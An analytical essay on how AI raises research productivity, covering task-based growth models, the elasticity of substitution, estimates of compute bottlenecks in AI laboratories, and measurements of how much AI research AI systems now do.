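So far, AI has raised productivity by taking over tasks. The best argument that tools and labor are really distinct is that a technology can also raise productivity without taking over any tasks. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) presents two models in which AI does this. In one, people need special expertise to use AI, and progress makes that expertise useful in more tasks. In the other, AI tools change which tasks people can do with the skills they have, and workers then move between tasks as wages change.

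The telescope didn't take over any astronomer's work, because no one was observing Jupiter's moons before it existed. The replacement claim, in the sense used for calculators, is therefore false of telescopes, though it is true of compilers. This difference doesn't depend on which elasticity one chooses.

The distinction between substitute and complement is harder to apply to AI, because it depends on how finely one divides the work. Suppose an AI system reads a psychologist's plan for a study of naps and points out that she needs a control group who rest without sleeping. If "design the study" is one task, the AI has made her better at it and automated nothing. But the same help counts as automation if "check the design for missing controls" is a separate task, which a colleague used to do.

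Even where the distinction is clear, it doesn't separate AI from older tools. FORTRAN both automated coding and opened programming to newcomers, and AI does the same. If the models from Agrawal and colleagues describe AI well, they make it look more like a traditional tool, while the reply to the past-tools argument depends on AI being less like one.

Their second model also affects the headcount claim, because it implies that a technology can stand in for an extra colleague without automating anything. In the model, productivity is especially sensitive to tasks that too few people can do. For example, a biology laboratory might have only one statistician, with a three-month queue. If AI lets the biologists do their own statistics, the laboratory gets much of the benefit of hiring a second statistician, even though people still do all the work.

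### Counting automation and augmentation

Agrawal and colleagues say they were motivated by growing evidence that people more often use today's AI to augment their work. One well-known source of such figures is the Anthropic Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude. It sorts conversations into five types, which it groups as "automation" or "augmentation." Automation covers directive conversations, in which the user hands over a task with little back-and-forth, and feedback loops, in which the user mostly passes back corrections or results. Augmentation covers conversations in which the user works through a task with Claude, asks it to check something, or tries to learn.

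On Claude.ai, the chat service, the lead between augmentation and automation changed twice in 2025. If these categories measured what kind of technology AI is, their shares ought to move slowly or in one direction. In January 2025, 56 percent of conversations were augmentation and 41 percent were automation. By August, automation was slightly ahead, at about 49 percent to 47. In November, augmentation led again, by 52 percent to 45. Anthropic (2026) reported in March 2026 that augmentation had increased slightly further by February.

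Anthropic suggested that new product features, such as file creation and memory between conversations, may have encouraged people to collaborate more with Claude in late 2025. It also thought the longer trend was still toward automation, since automation's share was higher in November than in January. Both could be true without Claude having changed from a tool into labor over the summer and back by the autumn.

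The way people reach the model makes a much larger difference. In September 2025, Anthropic found that automation made up 77 percent of business use through its programming interface, compared with about half of use on Claude.ai. The interface lets companies build Claude into their own software. By February 2026, the automated share of that business use had fallen sharply. Part of the fall may come from how the software divides the work, because more coding had moved to the interface through Claude Code, which splits a job into many small requests.

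Anthropic (2026) compared products directly in its June report. When people used the chat products to produce a blog post or article, the median conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the median Claude Code session that produced a blog post had a single human prompt. Among sessions with the same class of model, users also gave Claude more freedom in Claude Code. Similar writing tasks would therefore often get different labels depending on the product.

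Anthropic's March report found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were more likely than newer users to go back and forth with it and less likely to hand over a whole task. Anthropic had once suggested the opposite, that sophisticated users would delegate more. The experienced users also had more success, though this could partly be because people who got poor results had stopped using Claude.

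The index's categories describe how a person converses with the AI, but neither of the economists' tests depends on that. In the coding example, a researcher who gives the AI one instruction and accepts the program saves 10 hours, and the index would count that as automation. If she spends an hour refining the program with the AI, she saves nine hours, and the index would count that as augmentation.

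## How much does research speed up as more of its tasks are automated?

An AI system that saves 10 hours of coding doubles the speed of a project that takes 20 hours, but it hardly shortens one that takes 1,000. For research as a whole, the largest possible speedup in a task model depends only on task coverage (α) and the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ).

In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones ask what happens to growth when machines take over part of the work of producing ideas. Tadepalli (2026) adapts their approach to AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

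### The ceiling when automated tasks are free

Suppose research consists of many tasks of equal weight. Choose units so that L researchers, spread evenly over all the tasks, put L units of work into each. If r is the amount of work that goes into a task, research output is

R = [average of r^((σ−1)/σ) over all tasks]^(σ/(σ−1))

With no automation, r equals L everywhere, so R equals L too.

Now let a technology do a share α of the tasks, instantly and for free. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so a scarce task adds a large number to the average and an abundant one adds a small number. The automated tasks, with unlimited work going into them, add nothing. The researchers leave them and crowd onto the remaining share, 1−α, where each task now gets L/(1−α) units of work. The average is therefore (1−α) × [L/(1−α)]^((σ−1)/σ), and raising it to the power σ/(σ−1) gives the ceiling:

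maximum R = L(1−α)^(−1/(1−σ))

Tadepalli proves that no amount of AI labor can lift research capacity above this level while coverage stays at α.

The gain is the product of two factors. The first, 1/(1−α), comes from researchers moving from automated tasks to the ones only humans can do. At 50 percent coverage, they can spend twice as much time on each human-only task as before. The second, [1/(1−α)]^(σ/(1−σ)), arises because the automated tasks no longer limit output. A psychologist with automated statistics can run analyses that nobody would have attempted by hand, and learn a little more from each session with a volunteer. At σ = 0 this factor equals 1, because extra analysis adds nothing without extra sessions.

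The table gives the ceiling as a multiple of research output before automation. The last column uses Tadepalli's baseline σ.

| Task coverage | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.11 | 1.23 | 1.31 |
| 50% | 2 | 4 | 5.9 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 | 366 |

The ceiling on research output rises smoothly with coverage until coverage is full. Each time the human-only share halves, the ceiling rises by the same factor, which is 2 at σ = 0, 4 at σ = 0.5 and 5.9 at σ = 0.61. Each successive halving takes fewer points of coverage, so going from 90 to 95 percent has the same proportional effect as going from zero to 50 percent. At σ = 0.5, the first ten points of coverage add less than a quarter to research output, while going from 80 to 90 percent raises the ceiling from 25 times the original level to 100 times.

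Holden Karnofsky accepted that a small remainder of human work might hold everything up. In this model, the last 1 percent does limit research, but even at σ = 0 the limit is 100 times the old level. The human bottleneck disappears only at exactly 100 percent coverage.

Learning across tasks may also make the curve steep. The economist Philip Trammell, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026), expects that automating the second half of a job will matter much more than automating the first half. His reason is that someone who does one part of a job learns things that help with the other parts, and a machine might too. If machines also learn from one another's experience, automating two jobs would have more than twice the effect of automating one. The ceiling formula doesn't include these effects.

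It also assumes that researchers can do whatever work remains, which is optimistic. The former servants who did de Prony's arithmetic could not have done the work of the mathematicians who chose his formulas. If people whose tasks are automated can't move to the remaining tasks, the factor 1/(1−α) drops out. At 50 percent coverage and σ = 0.5, the ceiling is then 2 rather than 4, and at σ = 0 automation adds no research, although it still saves wages.

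### When AI labor is limited

Arithmetic on a modern computer can reasonably be treated as free and unlimited, but the work of AI systems that need scarce computing power cannot. Tadepalli therefore adds a variable, X, for the amount of AI labor, measured in researcher-equivalents.

In Tadepalli's model, extra copies of an AI system help only with tasks that the system can do. He wants to avoid the way standard growth models add up everybody's research into one quantity of effort. In those models, enough first-year computer science students would be better at AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible. The same reasoning would let enough copies of a weak AI system replace a strong one.

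If a laboratory assigns its people and AI as well as possible, its research capacity is

R* = [α^(1/σ) X^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−α)^(1/σ) L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), as long as α is at most X/(L+X)

R* = L + X, if α is higher

Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and AI labor equivalent to 30 more, so that X = 3L, and σ is 0.5. With 10 percent coverage, the laboratory produces 1.23 times as much as the ten researchers would alone. This is nearly the ceiling, because 30 researcher-equivalents are far more than a tenth of the tasks can use. With 50 percent coverage, it produces 3 times as much, and the ceiling is 4. With 90 percent coverage, it produces only 4 times as much, although the ceiling is 100.

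The laboratory had already reached 4 times its original output at 75 percent coverage. At that point, the AI works on three-quarters of the tasks and the people work on the remaining quarter, with equal effort going into every task. The laboratory then works like one with 40 researchers who can all do everything, so covering more tasks does not increase its output. If coverage rises to 90 percent and the people all stay on human-only tasks, the AI is spread too thinly. The best response is to send six of the ten researchers back to tasks the AI can do.

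Increasing coverage alone stops helping because it lets AI do more kinds of tasks without adding any AI labor. More AI labor would help at that point, as the next table shows for σ = 0.5.

| Task coverage | X = 3L | X = 30L | X = 300L | Unlimited AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 | 1.23 |
| 50% | 3 | 3.87 | 3.99 | 4 |
| 90% | 4 | 27 | 79 | 100 |
| 99% | 4 | 31 | 297 | 10,000 |

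In the top row, a hundredfold increase in AI labor adds less than half a percent to research output, much as a second calculator would add little to a laboratory. In the bottom row, the same increase raises output from 4 to 297 times the original level, so AI labor adds almost as much as the same number of new colleagues would. The equation is the same in both rows, but the headcount claim is nearly false in the top row and nearly true in the bottom one.

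These numbers should not be read as forecasts. Tadepalli's X counts only the computing power that runs AI researchers. He lists the computing power needed for experiments among the biggest potential bottlenecks his model omits, and including it would lower the large entries. The model also treats better work on a task as more work. If an AI chose research directions better than any person, the model would count that only as more AI labor on that one task, which may undervalue the AI.

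### Why a narrow tool leaves no visible trace

A free, instant calculator that takes over 10 percent of research work can add at most 11 percent to research capacity at σ = 0, 23 percent at σ = 0.5 and 31 percent at σ = 0.61, so roughly a quarter is a fair middle figure. The 10 percent is an assumed round number for a useful but narrow tool.

A gain of a quarter is large for any one invention, but it happens only once. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. If the calculator spreads through laboratories over 15 years, research capacity grows about 1.4 percentage points a year faster during those years, and after that the calculator no longer adds to its growth.

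The effect on incomes is smaller still. In the growth equation that Tadepalli uses, progress speeds up at most in proportion to the increase in research, and each advance is harder to find than the last. If every researcher got the calculator overnight, and if all of the roughly 2 percent annual growth in US income per person came from research, growth would rise to about 2.5 percent at most and then drift back. Ordinary booms and recessions change annual growth by more than that.

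Research can also get harder fast enough to cancel the gain quickly. The number of researchers needed to keep up Moore's Law rose more than 18-fold over about four decades, or around 7 percent a year. At that rate, a tool that makes research 25 percent more productive offsets about three years of rising difficulty.

A long series of such tools does not make growth in research capacity speed up either. Suppose ten tools arrive over a century and each takes over a tenth of the work that people still do. People are left with about 35 percent of the original work, and at σ = 0.5 the ceiling rises more than eightfold. But each tool multiplies the ceiling by the same 1.23, so research capacity grows at a steady rate of about 2 percent a year. Growth would speed up only if the tools arrived faster or each took a larger share of the remaining work than the last.

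This model therefore predicts little acceleration from narrow tools, even very successful ones. The past-tools argument is right about the history, but that history covers only the flat part of the curve and is little guide to the steep part. A sceptic can still reply that AI might stay on the flat part too. That depends on how much of research AI can automate, and we can't settle that from the record of calculators.

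The prediction also applies to research as a whole. A tool that covers a small share of all research may cover half the work in one specialty. The model implies that research in that specialty would at least double in speed if people can move to other tasks. Historians of computing-heavy fields should therefore find larger jumps than economists find in national statistics.

### What past automation did for growth

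Jones and Tonetti have tried to measure the effect of past automation in the US economy. For each sector, they had OpenAI's Deep Research, an AI tool that searches and summarizes sources, list 100 or more essential tasks and estimate how far each was automated at different dates. They call this measurement "heroic". In the private business sector, the automated share of tasks rose from 33 percent in 1950 to 55 percent in 1975, 72 percent in 2000 and 81 percent in 2023. The human share fell fairly steadily, by about 1.7 percent a year, which is more like the series of ten tools than a sudden takeover.

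How much growth came from automation depends on what one means by the term. If it means only the switch from a worker to a machine, the growth is zero, because a firm switches when the two cost the same and so saves nothing by switching. The gain comes later, as the machine keeps improving.

To account for that later gain, Jones and Tonetti imagine an economy in which machines improve as fast as they did in reality but can do only the tasks they did in 1950. At their preferred σ of 0.3, at least 87 percent of the 1950–2023 growth in total factor productivity (output growth that more labor and machinery do not explain) disappears. This also helps explain the puzzle of the 100 million transistors, because much of that improvement went into tasks that computers already did.

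The 87 percent figure is uncertain. A summary of the economists' February talk, Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), puts automation's contribution at around half, based on an earlier version of the paper. In the March version, the figure falls to 57 percent if σ is 0.1 and rises to 134 percent if σ is 0.5; a figure above 100 percent means that productivity would have shrunk without further automation. The result depends even more on Deep Research's judgments. If automation proceeded at half the pace it reported, the estimated minimum by which machine productivity growth exceeds human productivity growth falls from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the paper gives no figure for the lost growth in that case. Jones and Tonetti marked the March version as preliminary, and the National Bureau of Economic Research issued a newer version in November.

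Despite that uncertainty, the accounting suggests that automation probably had a large effect even though growth stayed near 2 percent. The estimates cover the production of goods and services rather than research, so they support this view of research tools only by analogy.

### Infinite software and the 2 percent

Jones and Tonetti also calculate how much output would rise if a fixed set of tasks became infinitely productive. If the set now accounts for a share s of gross domestic product (GDP), output rises by a factor of [1/(1−s)]^(σ/(1−σ)). Software accounts for about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent at σ = 0.5, 0.7 percent at σ = 0.25 and 6 percent at σ = 0.75. For all cognitive work, which they put at a third of GDP, they report a gain of 18 percent at σ = 0.3, though their formula gives closer to 19 percent.

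These gains are much smaller than the ceilings in the table, partly because the formula contains only one of the ceiling's two factors. It omits the gain from moving people and machines to other work. If everything now used to make software moved elsewhere, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4 percent instead of 2. The difference is larger for bigger shares. In a research field that employed only people, making a third of the tasks free at σ = 0.3 would raise output by 19 percent if the displaced researchers did nothing and by 78 percent if they all moved to the remaining tasks.

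The other reason is that the exercise holds coverage fixed. "Infinite software" here means an unlimited supply of what the software industry sells today, used for today's purposes, and excludes software that starts to run laboratories or negotiate contracts. The exercise is persuasive as a model of a perfect calculator, but it leaves out the prospect that excites AI developers, that software will take over tasks it doesn't do now.

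### How quickly the remaining tasks disappear

In Jones and Tonetti's projections, the share of tasks that are automated rises over time. New ideas improve machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. Jones and Tonetti model this loop at two speeds.

If machines improve as they have in the private business sector, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075. In 2060, people are 13 percent richer than they would be with constant growth. Over the next 75 years, it makes almost no difference whether the last 3 percent of tasks can ever be automated, because the economy is still far from automating them.

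If machines everywhere improve as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. No real economy can have infinite income, so this result probably means the model stops applying. In slides from May 2026, Jones shows a faster version of this case, with growth of 13 percent in 2040.

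Much of the gap between the two cases comes from the speed of automation. The share of tasks that people do halves in about 41 years at the private business rate of 1.7 percent a year, and in 16 to 17 years at the computer industry's rate of 4.2 percent. Both rates are historical, and most of the published disagreement is about whether AI will exceed them.

The blog Bayesian Investor disagrees with Jones and Tonetti and expects growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. Its main complaint is that their data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, before AI systems that learn across many tasks could have had much effect. Jones and Tonetti list some work that people seem likely to keep for several decades, such as calming a patient with dementia through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten. Bayesian Investor predicts that AI will outperform people by about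 2030 at whichever of these tasks growth requires, and that general-purpose robots will arrive around the end of the decade. The blog attributes nearly all of the disagreement to this forecast about robots.

The complaint about the data is fair, but the case for fast automation rests largely on tests of cognitive work. Bayesian Investor extends that trend to physical tasks, where the evidence is thinner. The blog also goes too far in arguing that σ "ceases to matter" once the weak links are no longer human labor. If energy becomes the scarce input, σ still determines how much an energy shortage reduces output. But a society can build power stations faster than it can raise and train people.

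*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* criticizes the structure of the model instead. In Jones and Tonetti's projections, a new idea raises productivity across all tasks in a fixed pattern. Dominic Coey points out that companies have strong incentives to aim their research at whichever task is the bottleneck. He also notes that the model has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that specifically improves AI. He doubts the parameters would stay the same, since AI may help scientists combine earlier work and choose more promising experiments.

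The point about incentives is weaker than it looks, because companies had the same incentives throughout the period Jones and Tonetti measured, so the 1.7 percent already reflects them. The point is stronger if AI makes bottlenecks easier to address, which is Coey's argument about the parameters. He concedes that suggesting extensions is far easier than building them. So far, his suggestions show that the projections could be too slow, but not by how much.

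Other economists think that even rapid automation would leave growth far below the optimists' forecasts. Moll and Imas say they are extremely bullish about what AI will be able to do, and they agree that standard growth theory allows growth to explode. But double-digit growth within 10 to 15 years would require several conditions at once. Automation would have to reach the whole economy quickly, and people would need the money and the desire to keep spending heavily on the goods and services it makes cheap. Firms would also have to invest, AI-driven cyberattacks would have to do little damage, and automated research would have to make technology advance explosively. Moll and Imas consider 4 to 5 percent a more reasonable baseline and have bet that growth in US income per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for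 a decade or two at least* (2026) adds that AI will not create land or natural resources, and that organizations and politics may adapt slowly.

Many of these obstacles matter much less for research than for GDP. Finishing a mathematical proof doesn't depend on kindergarten teachers or consumer demand. Imas's own work shows how far forecasts for research and GDP can diverge. According to EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026), he and his co-authors describe scenarios in which AI takes on the nonphysical work of science, and research output doubles in some fields and rises 15-fold in computer science and statistics. By the ceiling formula, a 15-fold gain would require at least 93 percent coverage at σ = 0, but only 74 percent at σ = 0.5 and 65 percent at σ = 0.61.

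## What is known about the elasticity of substitution in AI research?

The speedups in the task model vary widely with σ, but forecasters take their values of σ from estimates for factories and national economies. Tadepalli writes in an appendix that "No estimate of σ exists" for AI research. A 2025 study of four AI laboratories estimated an elasticity of substitution in AI research, but between a different pair of inputs.

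### Three elasticities

Before an AI laboratory can know whether a new training method works, someone has to think of the method, write the code and interpret the results, and the laboratory's chips have to run the tests. At least three elasticities matter here, and people often use σ for all of them.

The *person–AI elasticity* measures how easily an AI system can replace a person within one task, such as writing the code. In the task model, it is infinite for the tasks AI can do. The *task elasticity*, the σ in the ceiling formula, measures how well extra work on one task makes up for missing work on another. The *compute elasticity* measures how well thinking, whether by people or by AI, makes up for missing computing power. For example, careful planning might let the laboratory learn from 10 test runs what it would otherwise have learned from 50, replacing four-fifths of the computing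 with thinking.

A laboratory could have an infinite elasticity of substitution between people and AI, but an elasticity of zero between research labor and compute. Its AI systems would then be perfect substitutes for its staff, but adding more AI systems would not speed up research because the chips would take just as long to run the tests.

### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of the compute elasticity at leading AI companies. Their 27 observations cover DeepMind from 2014, OpenAI from 2016, Anthropic from 2022 and DeepSeek from 2023, all up to 2024.

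Whitfill and Wu's method assumes that each laboratory does its research as cheaply as it can. If computing power becomes cheaper relative to wages, a laboratory that can easily replace people with chips will buy much more computing power per employee. They estimated the elasticity from the strength of this response, using a regression that gave each company its own starting level.

In the computing-power version, where the two inputs are people and raw computing power, Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which would make the inputs strong substitutes. But larger models may need larger tests, so they also tried a frontier-experiments version, which replaces raw computing power with the number of experiments a laboratory can run at about the scale of its largest models. That estimate was −0.10 (standard error 0.18). A negative elasticity is impossible in their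 model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that more thinking adds nothing without more large experiments.

The same data can give elasticities above and below 1, as an invented example shows. Suppose wages stay the same while computing power becomes ten times cheaper, and a laboratory doubles its staff and buys 100 times as much computing power. Computing power per employee rises 50-fold, which implies an elasticity of 1.7. But suppose the laboratory's largest models have also grown 100-fold, so that a full-scale experiment needs 100 times as much computing power and costs ten times as much. The laboratory can then run only as many of these experiments as before, and the number per employee halves, which implies an elasticity of 0.3. People therefore look easier to replace if research depends on the amount of computing power than if it depends on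 the number of full-scale experiments.

Whitfill and Wu checked their results in several ways.

| Variation | Computing power | Frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Only 2020 onward | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| Only DeepMind | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different measure of computing prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Correction using local wages | 2.77 | 0.13 |

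They call the results qualitatively similar throughout. That is true of the right-hand column, but an elasticity of 0.89 is below 1, which indicates complements. The finding of substitutes therefore depends partly on how one measures the price of computing.

The weakest data are on research computing. Whitfill and Wu assume that it equals one-third of training computing for every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier experiments at each laboratory, and they warn that it could make the frontier estimate badly wrong. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a later estimate that experiments took 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 and final training runs took 10 percent. That puts the ratio of research to training computing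 at nine to one instead of one to three, although the two sources may define research and training differently.

### Objections and answers

Readers of an online version of the study raised several problems. One calculated that its method implied OpenAI spent about $30 million on research computing in 2023 and 2024 combined, when the company had spent at least $1 billion in 2024 alone. The authors replied that such an error doesn't change the elasticity if it is unrelated to the relative price of people and computing, but agreed that the gap should make everyone less certain.

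Another reader doubted that laboratories minimize costs in the way the method assumes. The reader guessed that Anthropic would gain more from extra researchers than from extra chips, yet it spent more on chips. Companies might be stockpiling chips for later, or buying them to serve customers. The authors accepted that their cost model might be wrong, since rapid hiring is expensive and large buyers of chips may get discounts.

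The most consequential objection was that better algorithms reduce the compute that experiments need, as well as making AI researchers more productive. Whitfill and Wu had argued that a self-sustaining acceleration (AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in people or chips) is implausible if the compute elasticity is below 1. In the discussion, one of them worked out that it could still happen if better algorithms raise the productivity of both labor and compute fast enough. A low elasticity is therefore weaker evidence against such an acceleration than the study suggests.

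At the time, the two researchers leaned toward the frontier-experiments version. They reasoned that if the computing-power version were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer. They admitted that this argument fails if both versions are wrong. Both researchers also co-wrote the 2026 paper by Cunningham and colleagues, which calls the findings "inconclusive". That seems right, given so few observations and so many guessed inputs.

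### Values from factories and national economies

Before that study, the argument about compute bottlenecks relied on an estimate from manufacturing. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research, so it cited one for US manufacturing. *Micro Data and Macro Technology* (Oberfield and Raval, 2014) had put the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital there at about 0.7. Epoch AI argued that a value this low would end an acceleration driven by software alone before efficiency had improved tenfold.

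Oberfield and Raval built their estimate from data on individual plants, counting both substitution within plants and shifts of production between them. The published version (Oberfield and Raval 2021) lowered the estimate to between 0.5 and 0.7. The next table shows why the revision matters by giving the speed of research, relative to today, when the amount of thinking grows but computing power stays fixed. It uses a CES function in which the two have equal weight.

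| Compute elasticity | Twice the thinking | 1,000 times | Unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 1.38 | 4.5 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 1.40 | 10 | 32 |
| 1 | 1.41 | 32 | No limit |
| 2.58 | 1.47 | 330 | No limit |

The 0.61 that Tadepalli uses for the task elasticity comes from Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation could affect the world economy. *GATE* starts from estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for the elasticity between labor and capital in whole economies, converts both ends of the range into the exponent that the CES function uses, and takes roughly the midpoint. (The exact midpoint gives 0.59.) It allows anything from 0.17 to 0.83. *GATE* then applies this labor-capital figure to how tasks combine across an economy, and Tadepalli applies it to how tasks combine in AI research.

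In Tadepalli's simulations, uncertainty about σ accounts for only 2 percent of the uncertainty over whether a self-sustaining acceleration occurs. This is limited evidence that uncertainty about σ matters little, because he considers only values up to 0.83 and his model leaves out computing power for experiments.

### Why factories may be a poor guide

Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the elasticity in AI research is probably higher than in manufacturing. Economists typically estimate the elasticity where the ratio of labor to capital varies by a factor of about two, while automated research could raise the amount of thinking by many orders of magnitude. Estimates also tend to be higher when firms have longer to adjust, and Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AI systems might reorganize research in days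 or weeks.

Davidson also argues that research needs experiments, and that computing power is only a means of running them. If an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. A sceptic could answer that only experiments near the frontier count, and that those keep getting more expensive. Davidson replies that the world's capacity for such experiments has shrunk over the past decade, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI computing, yet progress in algorithms did not slow. This is his best argument against an elasticity near zero. Whitfill and Wu cannot test it with their data, because they assume a constant number of frontier experiments at each laboratory.

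Davidson estimates that the elasticity is between about 0.83 and 1, working backward from the maximum speedup that unlimited thinking could produce. Unlimited thinking would let a laboratory design better experiments, run smaller ones, stop failures early and optimize all of its software. He finds it implausible that these improvements would speed up progress less than tenfold, and somewhat implausible that the maximum is below thirtyfold. He expects estimates from manufacturing to exaggerate the bottleneck, because a washing-machine factory has no equivalent of a smaller experiment.

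That is a reasonable intuition rather than a measurement, and it depends on giving thinking and computing equal weight. Tadepalli mentions an estimate that computing takes about two-thirds of research spending. With that weight, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.83 falls from 32 to less than 8, which Davidson would consider implausible. Davidson is open about his uncertainty, and puts the chance that better software alone could match the effect of a 100,000-fold increase in training computing within a year at 10 to 40 percent.

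### Experiments that could measure it

Epoch AI shares some of Davidson's doubts about the evidence. Its *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* cautions that models in which thinking alone drives progress overstate the case for acceleration if experiments still need as much computing as before. Researchers writing for Epoch AI in 2025 argued that further analysis of existing data would add little and that the debate needed experiments. They proposed giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much those researchers discover. They also proposed testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. If they do, laboratories have less need for frontier experiments. They doubted that experiments would settle everything, and very few organizations could afford the large runs.

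Cunningham and colleagues would randomize both the labor and the computing power that teams receive. Because this would be expensive, they suggest using AI labor in place of people, or asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. The survey would be cheap, but managers' guesses are unlikely to be precise enough to distinguish a low elasticity from a high one. In the "twice the thinking" column, progress rises by 33 percent if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 47 percent if it is 2.58. Asking about ten times the researchers would separate the two cases better, since progress would rise 1.8-fold at the lower elasticity and 4.6-fold at the higher.

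*Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (Trammell, 2026) proposes setting larger and larger groups of AI agents to work on one problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and measuring their progress over a fixed period. Trammell wants to find the point at which extra agents mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. He treats this as a separate limit from a shortage of research inputs. But if the agents shared a fixed set of chips, progress could also level off because they were waiting for the chips. The experiment would also have to vary the number of chips to tell the two limits apart.

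In 2026, neither Tadepalli nor Cunningham and colleagues estimated the task elasticity in AI research or improved on the 2025 estimates of the compute elasticity. Cunningham and colleagues partly avoid the problem by asking how much research effort rises when AI systems improve by one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They roughly calculate that effort must rise by about 15 percent per point for acceleration to sustain itself, and that recent progress has raised it by at most about 9 percent per point. Their calculation does not require a value for the compute elasticity today, but that elasticity determines how quickly the gains in effort would shrink as laboratories ran short of computing power for experiments.

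### When the researchers are AI systems

Even a good estimate from the past might not hold in the future. The CES function has the same elasticity at every scale, an assumption made for convenience. In the earlier coding example, AI was a perfect substitute for the researcher up to the fortieth hour and worth nothing after it. The elasticity for research as a whole could also change, though probably less abruptly. In the online discussion of the 2025 study, a coauthor noted that if the compute elasticity started above 1 and then fell below it, AI progress might accelerate for a while and then fizzle out.

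The switch from human to AI researchers could also change the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu assume that AI did no research work before 2025, so their estimates describe human researchers. AI researchers may be smarter or faster as well as more numerous, and Davidson expects computing limits to constrain gains in intelligence and speed less than gains in number. Whitfill and Wu also assume that the ability to predict a large experiment's result from a small one is fixed. If AI systems were better at this than people, laboratories would need fewer large experiments.

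Other differences could make extra AI researchers less useful. Trammell points out that copies of one model share its biases, and that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr.

AI systems that do research run on chips that a laboratory could otherwise use for experiments. This undermines Whitfill and Wu's method, which depends on the price of computing falling relative to wages. Cheaper chips lower the price of both AI labor and experiments, so the price ratio hardly changes.

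### A near-replacement or a limited aid

The compute elasticity affects how much AI speeds up research, but it does not distinguish AI labor from human labor. If experiments are the bottleneck, adding a researcher helps little, whether human or AI. Whether AI can replace a human researcher depends on how many of the researcher's tasks it can do and on the task elasticity, which nobody has estimated for AI research.

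Suppose a laboratory has ten researchers and AI labor equal to 30 more, and the AI can do half of the tasks. Tadepalli's formula compares the value of a little more AI labor with that of the same amount of human labor. At a task elasticity of 0.83, the top of GATE's range, the AI labor is worth about a quarter as much. At 0.5 it is worth one-ninth as much, and at 0.17, the bottom of the range, about 1/640 as much. At the top of the range, a manager could reasonably add four AI researchers instead of one human if the AI were cheap enough. At the bottom, the same AI would be a useful tool, but the laboratory would already have enough of it.

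## How much of AI research do AI systems do now?

The example of a laboratory with ten researchers and AI labor equal to 30 more assumed that the AI could do half of the tasks. Nobody has a firm figure for the real share. Anthropic and OpenAI both published measurements in 2026, and Tadepalli used tests of AI models to estimate how fast the share grows. Figures for the share itself range from none of the work to more than nine-tenths, largely because people count in different ways.

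### What a coverage figure needs

Claiming that AI does, say, 30 percent of AI research requires a list of tasks, a weight for each, and a rule for when a task counts as done by AI.

Both companies have used parts of a system that Epoch AI published in June 2026. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) adopts the system's division of AI research into six phases.

| Phase | What it includes |
|---|---|
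| Decide | What to work on, what to continue, where to put resources |
| Design | Research ideas and engineering specifications |
| Build | Code and datasets |
| Run | Training and test runs, hardware, serving models to users |
| Analyze | Experiments, models, deployment, outside work |
| Communicate | Findings, feedback, status, decisions |

Within these phases, Epoch AI lists 62 tasks and rates each from 0 (no AI) to 5 (fully automated). According to the website Globaia, AI already leads in writing code, reviewing it, generating training data and launching runs. Choosing what to work on, allocating computing power and deciding what to release get a 1, which means AI helps people think but people decide. No task gets a 5. The ratings are Epoch AI's best guesses, meant to start a discussion, and they describe usual practice rather than the most AI could do.

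Research tasks could be weighted by time, cost or importance. A decision about which direction to pursue might take a day but commit months of computing power, so it would count for much more by importance than by time. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes setting direction as a single-digit percentage of the work. An AI system that did everything else would do more than 90 percent of AI research, measured in hours.

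There is also no standard rule for when a task counts as "done by AI". In a labor market study, Anthropic gave full weight to tasks that people had automated and half weight to tasks where AI helped them. In other work, Anthropic adjusted coverage for how often Claude succeeds and how long each task takes. With this adjustment, data entry keyers and radiologists looked much more affected than they did under raw coverage, and software developers looked relatively less affected.

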